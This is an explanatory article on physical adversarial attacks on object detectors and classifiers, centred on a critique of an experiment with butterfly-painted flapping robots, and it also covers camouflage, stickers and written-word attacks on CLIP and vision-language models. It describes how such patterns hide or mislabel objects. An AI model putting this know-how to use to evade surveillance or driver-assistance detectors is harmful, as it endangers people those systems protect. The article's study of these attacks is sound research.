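# Moving objects and adversarial camouflage as physical attacks on neural object detectors

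## How does a detector find an object, and what is a physical attack?

An object detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a position and a name. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras use detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles and road signs. A physical attack is a change to a real object or scene, made before the camera records it, that causes the detector to make an error, such as a sticker on a road sign or a painted pattern on a car. The best-known early attacks used stationary objects, but many of the things a detector has to find move, which changes their size, angle and sharpness in the image. These changes could make a pattern that works on a parked car fail. They could also cause errors when there is no pattern, and telling which has happened requires some knowledge of how a detector works.

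Detectors grew out of classifiers, which give one label, or a ranked list of labels, to a whole image. Given a photograph of a street, a classifier might return "traffic light" first and "car" second, with no indication of where the car is or whether there are five of them. A detector returns a box (four numbers), a confidence score and a class for each object it finds (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). An attack on a classifier swaps one label for another, because a classifier normally returns some label whatever the image. A detector can return nothing, so an attack on it can also make an object disappear from its output.

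### One frame, step by step

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes YOLO, a detector simple enough to follow by hand. The software resizes the frame to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell containing an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. For each cell, the network predicts two candidate boxes, each consisting of five numbers: two coordinates for its centre, a width, a height and a confidence score. That makes 98 candidate boxes per frame, regardless of how many objects are in it. The network also predicts one set of class probabilities per cell, on the assumption that the cell contains an object. The original version has 20 of these probabilities, one for each class in the training data.

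The box confidence has a precise meaning. In training, its target is zero if the cell contains no object, and otherwise the overlap between the candidate box and the true box that a person drew around the object. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, so that identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. On the road there is no true box to compare with, and the network can only estimate the confidence from the pixels. The software then multiplies:

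score for "car" = probability of "car", given an object × box confidence

A car with a class probability of 0.96 and a box confidence of 0.94 scores about 0.90, the product of the two. A pattern on the car can therefore reduce the score by lowering either factor.

The software then discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same car, particularly if the car is large and spreads over many cells. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, sets the scores of boxes that overlap it too much to zero, and repeats with the best box that remains. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of a much later model in the YOLO family, writes the rule as IoU(M, b) ≥ N, where M is the best box, b is the box that loses its score, and N is a fixed limit on their overlap. If N is 0.5, a second box that overlaps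 the first by 0.7 is removed, while a box around the next car that overlaps it by 0.1 stays.

YOLO is a one-stage detector because it produces boxes and labels in a single pass. The standard two-stage detector is Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Its first network slides over a map of image features and tries nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each of roughly 2,400 positions. It gives each box an "objectness" score, which rates how likely the box is to hold an object of any kind. A second network then labels and adjusts the best candidates, about 300 per image. An attacker can therefore target either stage, since the second network labels only the candidates it receives from the first.

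The third main design uses a transformer, a type of network in which every part of the input can influence every other part. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced this design, called DETR, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. DETR has a fixed number of slots, many more than there are objects in a typical image, and gives each slot either a box and a class or the label "no object". Training matches each true object to exactly one slot, so the network learns not to produce duplicates and needs no separate step to remove them. In their tests, DETR did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects and worse on small ones.

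These families have since borrowed from each other. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most detectors built on convolutional networks (the older type, which scans an image with small filters) still depend on non-maximum suppression, but that YOLO26 can work without it. The paper, which comes from the company that makes YOLO26, also describes the YOLO family as the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry.

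Most detectors of all three designs process each video frame independently, so detecting a car in frame 11 does not help them detect it in frame 12. A tracker may run after the detector to link detections from successive frames into the path of one object and bridge gaps where the detector missed it.

### Adversarial examples, on screen and on objects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. In the basic digital version, the attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y and looks for a small change δ that makes the network's error as large as possible:

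maximise L(x + δ, y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and ε is a limit that keeps the change hard to see. A physical attack has to survive two further steps, which *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls manufacturing and re-sampling. Someone prints or paints the pattern, and a camera then records it from varying distances and angles and in varying light. Both steps lose detail and tend to destroy faint noise, so most physical attacks use bold patterns that anyone can see.

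A patch is a printed or displayed pattern that covers part of an object. Patches are easy to make and attach, but a flat patch distorts on a curved object, and a camera behind the object may not record it. Adversarial camouflage covers most or all of the surface, like the paint on a car or the print on a garment, so it can in principle work from many sides.

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, sort attacks by their outcome. A hiding attack, which they call "vanishing", leaves an object undetected, while a mislabelling attack causes it to be given the wrong label. Fabrication attacks, which make a detector report objects that do not exist, matter less for camouflage.

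An attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can calculate how each change to the pattern would shift the output. Such access is often unrealistic outside the laboratory, so the attacker has to hope that the attack transfers, meaning that the pattern also works against a network it wasn't computed for. Winter and colleagues found that recent attacks transferred poorly from convolutional detectors to transformer detectors. However, they tested digital changes to whole images, so a painted car might not show the same gap.

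### Counting successes

Suppose a set of test images contains 20 cars, and a detector puts correct boxes around 16 of them and two false boxes around other things. Its recall is 16/20, or 80%, and its miss rate is 20%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is 16/18, or 89%. A box usually counts as right if its label is correct and its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold generally finds more cars but lets in more false boxes. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes.

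The attack success rate is the share of trials or frames in which the attack causes the intended error, but Winter and colleagues show that nearly every paper defines it differently. One group counted a mislabelled object as a success if the overlap exceeded 0.3. Another required an overlap of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varied by detector. Success rates from different papers are comparable only if these details match.

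Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the threshold alone. If adversarial camouflage lowers the score of the car's box from 0.90 to 0.40, the software deletes the box at a threshold of 0.50, and the attack has hidden the car. At a threshold of 0.25, the box stays and the attack has failed. AP is less sensitive to this choice because it covers the whole range of thresholds. It can fall even when the car is still detected at 0.25, because false boxes that score between 0.40 and 0.90 now rank above the car.

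A success rate also means little without a clean baseline, the network's performance on the same object and scene without the attack. Suppose a detector misses a camouflaged car in 40 of 100 frames, an apparent success rate of 40%. It might also miss the same car in plain paint in 30 of those 40 frames, perhaps because the car is far away or in shadow. If it detects the plain car in all 70 other frames, the camouflage caused only 10 new errors in those 70 frames, or 14%.

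Real experiments show the same effect. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed ordinary and altered images and photographed the printouts with a phone. In the condition where the attack worked best on randomly chosen images, a classifier got only 36.4% of the altered images right. It got 79.8% of the unaltered ones right, so about a fifth of the photographs would have been misclassified without the attack. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, correct for this by counting an error as a success only if the network correctly classifies the clean object from the same distance and angle. This comparison is straightforward for a road sign but much harder for a moving object, because the clean and altered objects have to pass through the same positions, at the same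 speed and in the same light.

### What is moving?

"Movement" can mean four different things in these experiments, and they do not have the same effect on the image.

The whole object may move, as when a car drives past a fixed camera. Its size and angle change from frame to frame, and a long enough exposure blurs the car but not the background. Parts of the object may also move relative to each other, as when a walking person's legs swing and shirt creases, or a flapping-wing robot beats its wings. The pattern on the object then changes shape, and some of it may fold out of view. If only the camera moves, the object's size and angle change much as they would if the object had moved, but the background also shifts and blurs, and the lighting on the object stays the same. Several of these can happen at once, as when a car with a camera approaches a pedestrian crossing the road.

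A result for one case may not hold for another. A pattern that still fools a detector as a camera drives past can tolerate changes in distance and angle, and perhaps some blur, but it may not tolerate creasing.

### The first physical attacks, 2016 to 2018

The attacks that established the field were all on classifiers, and the objects or faces involved were still or nearly still. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames for a white-box attack on face recognition. Three wearers avoided recognition at least 80% of the time, while attempts to pass as a particular other person succeeded between 16% and 88% of the time, depending on the pair. Kurakin and colleagues made their printed photographs the same year, without allowing for the effects of the camera. Coarse alterations survived printing and photographing better than fine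 ones, and in follow-up simulations blur, noise and image compression undid many more of the attacks than changes in brightness or contrast did. In 2017 Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised over many simulated views, a method known as expectation over transformation. Of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, a classifier labelled 82 "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label, and got two right; it recognised an unaltered print every time. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. Their classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and labelled a clean stop sign correctly in every sampled frame. The camera moved but the sign did not, and the researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by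 hand, so the classifier did not have to locate it. When they cropped more loosely, the attack's success rate fell to about 70%. A reply soon followed, titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but by December of that year Eykholt's group had an improved version that worked against the detector YOLO.

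## What did the flapping-wing robot experiments show?

Eykholt's group attacked a stationary stop sign, filming it as their camera moved past. In early 2020, a team from Purdue University and the University of Chicago tested moving objects instead. *Bio-Inspired Adversarial Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how they painted three flying robots to look partly like butterflies, filmed them in flight, and ran a classifier and a detector on the footage. The classifier labelled one of the robots "butterfly" in almost every frame, and the detector drew no boxes in two of the three videos. The team concluded that paint and movement can each defeat a neural network. However, their five-page workshop paper reports no tests of an unpainted robot or a motionless one, so it is hard to say what caused the errors.

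The idea came from the praying mantis. Its colour matches the plants around it, brown in dry areas and green in wet ones, and it rocks like a plant in the wind when it moves. The team also wanted to avoid computing a pattern against one particular network, the way the makers of the 3D-printed turtle had. They argued that a physical attack should also work against networks that do not exist yet, because a defender can replace a network at any time. They therefore copied their patterns from butterflies instead of optimising them.

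### The robots and the footage

The robots were ornithopters, which fly by flapping their wings. All three had the head and body of a bird, a tail like a small aircraft's, and two pairs of wings, one coloured and one transparent. They differed only in their paint. The orange robot had a black body and orange wings with black stripes. The white robot kept its original colours, but the team added several black dots to its wings. The black robot had a few white dots on its wings and tail, to imitate a mostly black butterfly. Each robot therefore had superimposed patterns, meaning features of several object classes on one object.

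The team filmed the flights with a Sony DSC-RX10 camera, which compressed the video as it recorded, and extracted frames of 1920 by 1080 pixels at equal intervals. They did not report the shutter speed, the distance to the robots or the lighting. Shutter speed and distance matter a good deal for the detector results because they determine how blurred and how small the robots appeared.

### What the classifier made of the paint

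The classifier was Inception V3, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. Its top labels for the robots included several kinds of butterfly, but also necklace, sweatshirt, crampfish (a kind of electric ray), mask, quill pen, umbrella and bow tie. It did not label any frame as a bird. Xi and colleagues did not find the odd labels surprising, since none of the 1,000 classes matches the robots exactly and the classifier has to choose from among them.

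They then retrained the network on nine classes: real bird, real butterfly, robot, frog, lion, black cat, white rat, fish and jellyfish. They did this three times, each time using frames from two of the robot videos as training examples of "robot" and frames from the third as the test. The table shows how many test frames received each label.

| Robot in the test video | Frames | "Butterfly" | "Robot" | "Bird" | "Black cat" |
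|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange with black stripes | 240 | 233 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| White with black dots | 264 | 182 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Black with white dots | 203 | 1 | 195 | 4 | 3 |

The orange robot gives the best evidence for a mislabelling attack, with 97% of its frames labelled "butterfly". The team's explanation, that orange wings with black stripes are a strong identifying feature of butterflies, seems plausible. But the way they split the data allows another explanation. The network that labelled the orange robot was trained on only a white robot and a black one, while its training data probably included orange butterflies. It might have made the same mistake with a plain orange robot, and might not have made it if the training videos had included another orange robot. In that case, the paint would still cause the error, but only because the network was trained on so few robots, and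 a larger training set could fix it.

The black robot's paint was also meant to resemble a butterfly, but it failed. The classifier correctly labelled 96% of the frames "robot" and only one frame "butterfly". Xi and colleagues suggest that black paint makes the robot's shape stand out. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. They also conclude that camouflage over the whole body works better than minor changes, and they count the black robot among the minor changes, although they describe painting it black. If that counts as a full repaint, then the other fully repainted robot was labelled "butterfly" in 97% of frames, the black one in less than 1%, and the white robot with a few dots in 69%.

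The white robot comes closest to an unpainted control, which makes its result the hardest to interpret. The black dots may have caused the network to classify an otherwise recognisable robot as a butterfly, or the network may already have classified the original design as a butterfly, with the dots having little effect. Filming the same robot before adding the dots would have provided a baseline to show which explanation was correct.

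The white robot's labels were split between "butterfly" (69%) and "robot" (31%). Xi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network picks unpredictably among matching patterns, because it must give a single label to an image that contains evidence for more than one. The split could also depend on the robot's pose, with "butterfly" when the wings face the camera and "robot" when the body does, but they did not report which frames received which label. They also claim that such camouflage could cause a targeted mistake, one that the attacker chooses in advance. That is hard to reconcile with their view that the network's choice is unpredictable, and only one of the three robots would have reliably given an attacker the label "butterfly".

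The 707 frames are closer to three independent observations, one for each robot, than to 707, because the frames within each video were nearly copies of each other. The team plotted the images using principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers so that similar images lie close together. The photographs of real birds and butterflies formed two large, loose clusters, whereas the frames of the three robots formed three small, tight ones. The 233 "butterfly" labels for the orange robot are therefore closer to one observation than to 233.

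The team also did not report the retrained classifier's accuracy on real birds and butterflies. If it applied the label "butterfly" too often, the orange and white results would mean less. Every robot was flying in every test frame, so the table provides no evidence about whether movement affected the labels. A motionless robot with the same paint might have received the same ones.

### What the detector found

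For the second experiment, the team ran the YOLOv3 detector on the same three videos. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) describe YOLOv3 as a set of small improvements on the previous version of YOLO. It predicts boxes at three scales so that it can find both small and large objects.

YOLOv3 drew no boxes in the videos of the orange and white robots. In the video of the black robot, it briefly drew two boxes around the white dots on the tail while the robot flew with its back steadily towards the camera. It labelled both boxes "remote", as in remote control, with scores of 0.71 and 0.61. In a separate run on extracted frames, the detector drew a box around part of the white robot's wings, centred on the black dots, and labelled it "clock" with a score of 0.58.

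Xi and colleagues also give an example without paint, a video in which YOLOv3 could not detect a man rolling a kayak with a paddle as he floated down a river. They give no numbers for this video.

The paper describes the detector as "blind" and treats the flapping as a hiding attack. That description doesn't fit the frames in which the detector reported remotes and a clock very well. In those frames, the detector responded to the painted dots, but it drew the box in the wrong place and chose the wrong label. Without the dots, it might have reported nothing.

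### Which labels could it give?

A detector can report only the classes on its label list, and the paper is unclear about which list each run used. Xi and colleagues write that YOLOv3 can detect up to 9,000 classes and that the clock detection came from a YOLOv3 trained on 9,000 ImageNet classes. The project web page they refer to, *YOLO*, has no such model. The network with more than 9,000 categories was YOLO9000, which *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes as a stronger version of YOLOv2, the predecessor of YOLOv3. Redmon and Farhadi tested YOLOv3 on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 80 classes, and the web page's instructions for processing a video use the same 80.

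The video run therefore most likely used COCO's list of classes. The clock may have come from the same network or from YOLO9000, since "clock" is a COCO class too. If it came from YOLO9000, the video run and the frame run tested different detectors, so comparing their results is of little use.

COCO's 80 classes include bird, aeroplane, kite, remote and person, but neither robot nor butterfly. YOLOv3 is trained to give a high objectness score where a person has marked an object from one of these classes, and a low score almost everywhere else, so a butterfly in a training photograph counts as background. It also scores each label independently, so it doesn't have to choose the best of 80 poor matches, as a classifier would. YOLOv3 may therefore have ignored the robots only because they belong to none of its classes. Under COCO's scoring rules, a box labelled "bird" around a robot would even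 count as a false detection.

The missing labels cannot explain the failure to detect the kayaker, because "person" is a COCO class. But rolling a kayak turns the paddler upside down and puts him under water part of the time, which would make him hard to detect at any speed. The obvious comparison would have been the same man sitting still in the same kayak.

### Does flapping break the link between frames?

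Xi and colleagues believe the detector failed because flapping "reduces the dependency among the video frames", but YOLOv3, like most detectors, processes each frame independently. Shuffling a video's frames would not change the boxes it returns for each one. Weaker links between frames therefore cannot make the network itself miss a robot. They come close to this point when they suggest testing recurrent networks, which do carry information from one frame to the next.

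The results are harder to interpret because the software around the network may average its outputs over several frames. YOLO runs on Darknet, a program by Redmon that also processes video. An older copy of Darknet's video code, ROS's *demo.c*, is in the documentation of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of robotics software. This code stores the network's outputs for the three most recent frames and averages them before selecting boxes. It appears to predate YOLOv3, but the averaging seems to have continued. A later copy of Darknet's detector code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, has an averaging option with a default of three. A robotics version by Bjelonic (2016), which runs YOLOv3 according to its ROS listing, also has an averaging function and a three-frame setting in *YoloObjectDetector.hpp*.

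Averaging of this kind would make moving objects harder to detect, because each output belongs to a fixed cell of the image. If a hovering robot gets a box confidence of 0.6 in the same cell for three frames, with a class probability close to 1, the average is 0.6, and the program draws the box at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Now suppose the robot flies through three cells in three frames, with a confidence of 0.6 in a different cell each time and almost zero in the others. Each cell averages about 0.2, and the program draws nothing, even at a threshold of 0.25. At YOLOv3's finest scale, with the settings in the web page's example, a cell is only about 37 pixels wide in a 1920-pixel-wide frame, so a fast robot could easily cross one between frames.

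So the paper's explanation could be wrong about the network but partly right about the program. The paper does not name the software used for the videos or give its threshold, and the default is 0.25 on the YOLO web page but 0.5 in the later code. If averaging caused the weakness, it has little to do with wings. The same weakness would affect the detection of anything that crosses the image quickly, and switching the averaging off would remove it.

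The paper itself contains two simpler explanations. The first is motion blur, the smearing caused by movement while the shutter is open, which flapping produced in many frames. The second is that the robots kept turning and showing different sides to the camera. The black robot's tail was detected briefly while the robot's back steadily faced the camera, which fits both explanations. It also fits averaging, because a steady view tends to keep the outputs similar from frame to frame. YOLOv3 compares its boxes with true boxes only during training, and nobody trained it on these videos, so the results can't be explained by the paper's other suggestion, that fast movement makes it hard to match frames with a "ground truth" object.

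The robots' size in the frame may also have mattered. Redmon and Farhadi report an average precision of 18.3 on COCO's small objects, 35.4 on medium ones and 41.9 on large ones. In the web page's example, the software shrinks each frame to 416 pixels wide, so a robot 150 pixels wide in the original video would end up about 32 pixels wide. Xi and colleagues did not report how large the robots appeared. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector boxed a few dots on a tail, which are smaller than the robot itself.

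The short label list seems the most likely reason for the empty videos, with blur, turning, size and possibly averaging making detection even harder. The experiment does not rule out a real effect of flapping.

### The claim to be first

Xi and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first physical attack with a moving object. Work from 2019 contradicts this, because another group had designed an adversarial T-shirt to hide a walking person from a detector. Posters that mislead trackers also date from 2019, but they are a weaker counterexample because the poster stays still while the tracked object moves in front of it. A third 2019 paper, which *VFACamou* (2026) cites among earlier attacks, used patches to hide people from surveillance cameras, though a person can carry a patch while standing still.

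Xi and colleagues cited none of this work. The four physical attacks they discussed were the eyeglass frames, the printed photographs, the stop sign and the turtle, all of which they described as stationary. A narrower claim may still hold, because they proposed that movement could itself be the attack, whereas the T-shirt's designers had to make a pattern work despite movement. Using movement as the attack was a less familiar idea, but it is also the part of their paper with the least evidence.

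### Separating paint from motion

Nobody appears to have published a replication. The nearest later work, *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023), proposed mounting a computed image on one drone to mislead the network that steers another. It optimised the image together with its position in the second drone's view, and tested the method on a public network and dataset. Its results don't show whether butterfly paint or flapping wings cause errors.

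Anyone with the original videos could answer some of the questions without filming again. They could run YOLOv3 on each frame separately, with averaging off, and compare the boxes with those from the video program. They could lower the confidence threshold to see whether the robots scored just under it or close to zero. If enlarging the part of each frame that contains the robot made boxes appear, the robot's small size in the frame would explain much of the failure to detect it.

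The simplest experiment to separate the effects of paint and motion would test a plain robot and a painted one, each both motionless and flapping. A mechanical rig could carry both robots along the same path, so that distance, angle and light match. The detector would need "robot" on its label list and training examples in many colours, excluding the test robots. If it missed the plain robot in 5% of frames when still and 40% when flapping, and the painted robot in 15% and 50%, paint would add 10 percentage points in either case and flapping would add 35, so movement would account for most of the effect. If the detector instead missed the painted, flapping robot in 90% of frames, the combined effect would be far greater than the sum of the separate effects, which would be the most interesting result for an attacker.

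A few more experiments would narrow down the causes. Moving a robot along the path with its wings fixed, and then flapping its wings while it stays in place, would separate the effect of moving the whole object from the effect of moving its parts. Repeating the flights with a very short exposure would remove most of the blur, so any remaining misses would need another explanation. Painting a robot in the butterfly's colours but scrambling the pattern would show whether the classifier responds to the markings or only to the colours. Each condition would need several robots and many separate passes. Each pass would count as one observation, because neighbouring frames are too alike to count separately.

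The comparison should also include real birds and butterflies filmed at the same apparent size and speed. If the detector also misses a large share of flying birds, its failure to find a bird-shaped robot is better evidence that it has trouble with small, fast objects than that the camouflage works.

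## Why do several patterns on one object confuse a classifier?

The last step of a classifier makes the labels compete, and which pattern on an object wins depends on what the network learned in training. Researchers still disagree about what that is. Xi and colleagues concluded that a classifier picks unpredictably among the patterns, which is partly right, but no chance is involved, and the same frame always gets the same label.

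### How labels compete

A convolutional classifier turns an image into features, which are numbers that measure how strongly certain edges, colours, textures or parts appear in each area. Networks such as Inception V3 average each feature over the whole image, then score each class with a weighted sum of those averages. Black stripes on orange might add to the score for "butterfly", and a beak to the score for "bird". Because of the averaging, a pattern that covers a large area tends to affect the scores more than a small one.

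A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a class = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose the list has only three labels, and a painted robot scores 2.0 for butterfly, 1.5 for robot and 0.5 for bird. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which give probabilities of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. If the robot then turns and shows more of its body, raising the robot score to 2.3, the probabilities become about 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. The label changes to "robot" although the butterfly score is still 2.0. Two close scores and a robot that keeps turning would be enough to produce a split like the white robot's.

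Softmax also discards the overall strength of the evidence. Scores of −8.0, −8.5 and −9.5 give the same three probabilities as 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, because only the differences matter. An object that resembles none of the classes can therefore get a confident label, which helps explain the "necklace" and "electric ray" labels in the robot videos.

YOLOv3 scores each label separately, using 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). The original scores become 0.88 for butterfly, 0.82 for robot and 0.62 for bird, and raising the robot score leaves the other two unchanged. If the box confidence is close to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector returns all three labels for one box. If all three scores are lowered by 10, it returns none. DETR's labels compete with each other, but one of them is "no object", so DETR can also return none.

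An attacker who paints butterfly markings on a robot can stop a classifier from labeling it "robot" just by raising the score for "butterfly". If a detector scores each class separately, the same markings might only add a second label. To hide the robot from that detector, the paint has to weaken the evidence that the robot is there.

### Shape against texture

The best-known experiment on conflicting patterns is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images from 16 classes. Most combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. The four networks they tested had already classified every source image correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 classes.

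One image showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had classified the original photograph as a tabby cat with 71% probability. It assigned the altered image a 64% probability of Indian elephant, 26% of indri (a kind of lemur) and 10% of black swan. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50's matched it 22% of the time. For the other three networks, the figure ranged from 17% to 43%.

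Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a network can do well on ImageNet by adding up evidence from many small areas, without combining them into an outline. They cite an earlier network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, yet had the right label among its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs, against 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The share of its answers that matched an object's shape rather than its texture rose from 22% to 81%, which suggests that the preference for texture came largely from the training data. The retrained network handled almost every distortion they tried better than the original did, but not blur, which is a drawback for recognising moving objects.

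Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the transferred textures also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines. The textures also filled the background as well as the object, so they could add evidence over a larger area. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

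The objection about the background matters most for painted objects. An attacker can paint a robot's wings but not the sky behind them, so the original test probably overstates how well paint would work. The objection about mixed cues matters less, because an attacker doesn't care whether the stripes work as texture, colour or small shapes.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of making two cues conflict. They cut images into tiles and shuffled them, using 9 tiles to disrupt the overall shape and 36 to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of a part. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP, in the last column, is a network trained to match images with written descriptions.

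| Cue disrupted | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97 | 83 | 94 | 96 |
| Local shape | 76 | 28 | 62 | 76 |
| Texture | 98 | 80 | 87 | 95 |
| Colour | 100 | 92 | 95 | 98 |

They conclude that older convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The gap between 28% and 80% is large, but the two treatments were not equally severe. By their measures, the filter left about half the texture in the images, whereas shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. The results show that local shape is important to these networks, but they are weaker evidence that texture is unimportant.

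The two experiments also measure different things, because a network may depend on local shape in ordinary photographs and still classify by a striking texture when someone adds one. Superimposed patterns add a cue and leave most of the object's shape in place, so the conflict test is closer to what happened to the robots. Removing cues is closer to a hiding attack. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes patches that draw a detector towards false objects from patches that weaken the features of a person, and cites Burgert and colleagues in support of the second approach.

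### Newer tests and newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another problem with the 2018 test, which counts only a few of the possible labels. If a network's top three labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and the test allows only "cat" and "dog", it records "cat" even though "rabbit" ranked first. With all labels allowed, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks gave the shape's label to only 4% of the conflict images and the texture's label to 21%. Most of the images got a label that matched neither cue, so an attacker who mixes two classes can easily produce a third.

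Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with clean images of shapes and of textures, and measured how high the correct label ranked among all the network's labels. ResNet-50's texture preference, where 0.5 means no preference, was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the old images. Two families of large modern networks, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favoured shape. The new test measures how well a network recognises each cue in a clean image, so it doesn't show which cue the network would follow if both were on the same object.

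Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, favor shape more than the older networks do but less than people do. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave such models the 2018 conflict images and offered them the 16 classes. The models chose the shape in about 53% to 74% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Changing the wording of the question could move the figure as low as 49% or as high as 72%. Which pattern determines the answer therefore depends partly on the prompt, which the attacker may never see.

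More recent work suggests that surface appearance still matters a lot. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly follow texture in the older kind of test, where texture and shape conflict, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape. Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, compared colour images with plain silhouettes for 26 vision-language models. On 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79% correct to 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78% to 23%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65% to 53%. They attribute the drop to a dependence on texture. However, turning an image into a silhouette also removes its colour and all its inner contours, and they shrank the silhouettes to 200 pixels at most, so the loss of texture may explain only part of the drop. Stronger models have since replaced all three of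 these.

### Written words as a conflicting cue

An attacker can also add a conflicting cue by writing a word on a piece of paper. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so a picture of the word "taxi" and a picture of a taxi can both match the label "taxi". *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests printed word stickers on a household robot that uses CLIP, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing this effect.

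In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how much a written word can mislead a classifier. They used 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. As a baseline, they used the same photographs with the word covered in the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Across 99 networks of CLIP's general type, the word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and one version of CLIP fell from 99% to 34%.

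Several LLaVA models, which combine that same version of CLIP with a language model, did better. The 13-billion-parameter model got 58% right and the 34-billion-parameter model got 85%, so a larger language model seems able to correct some of the errors. GPT-4o fell only from 99% to 97%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99% to 91%. However, the models had only two options, so every error counted as choosing the written word. A longer list would show how often the word determines the label.

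Two studies adapt the Stroop test, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to answer with the word, and that CLIP represents the shapes of words more strongly than colours. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) found similar interference when fairly recent models had to identify the font of a text. When the text spelled the name of a different font, accuracy fell from 57% to 30% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 34% to 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Guessing would get about 7%.

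Language doesn't always override the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a test with objects whose colours contradict what language would lead a model to expect. The models reported the colour in the image for 64% to 79% of the clean images. In a separate test with conflicting image and text, all six models gave more weight to the image when it was the more reliable source.

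### What animals gain from false patterns

Biologists have studied similar conflicts in animals for much longer. The natural counterpart of a mislabelling attack is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless animal resembles one that predators avoid, as when a hoverfly looks like a wasp.

For *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) printed insects that were part fly and part wasp. They trained wild great tits to expect a mealworm under a fly and nothing under a wasp. After about ten days of practice with the mixed forms, the birds could tell even a three-quarters-wasp print from the real wasp pattern. Praying mantises were easier to fool, and treated a print halfway between fly and wasp much like a wasp.

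In one of their experiments, birds learned to avoid two species of wasp and then met prints that combined features of both. These were no safer than prints that resembled one wasp equally well but were unlike the other. A print's protection depended on how closely it matched the wasp it most resembled. If networks behaved the same way, a robot that was part bird, part aircraft and part butterfly would have no advantage over a good copy of a butterfly. Nobody seems to have tested this on networks.

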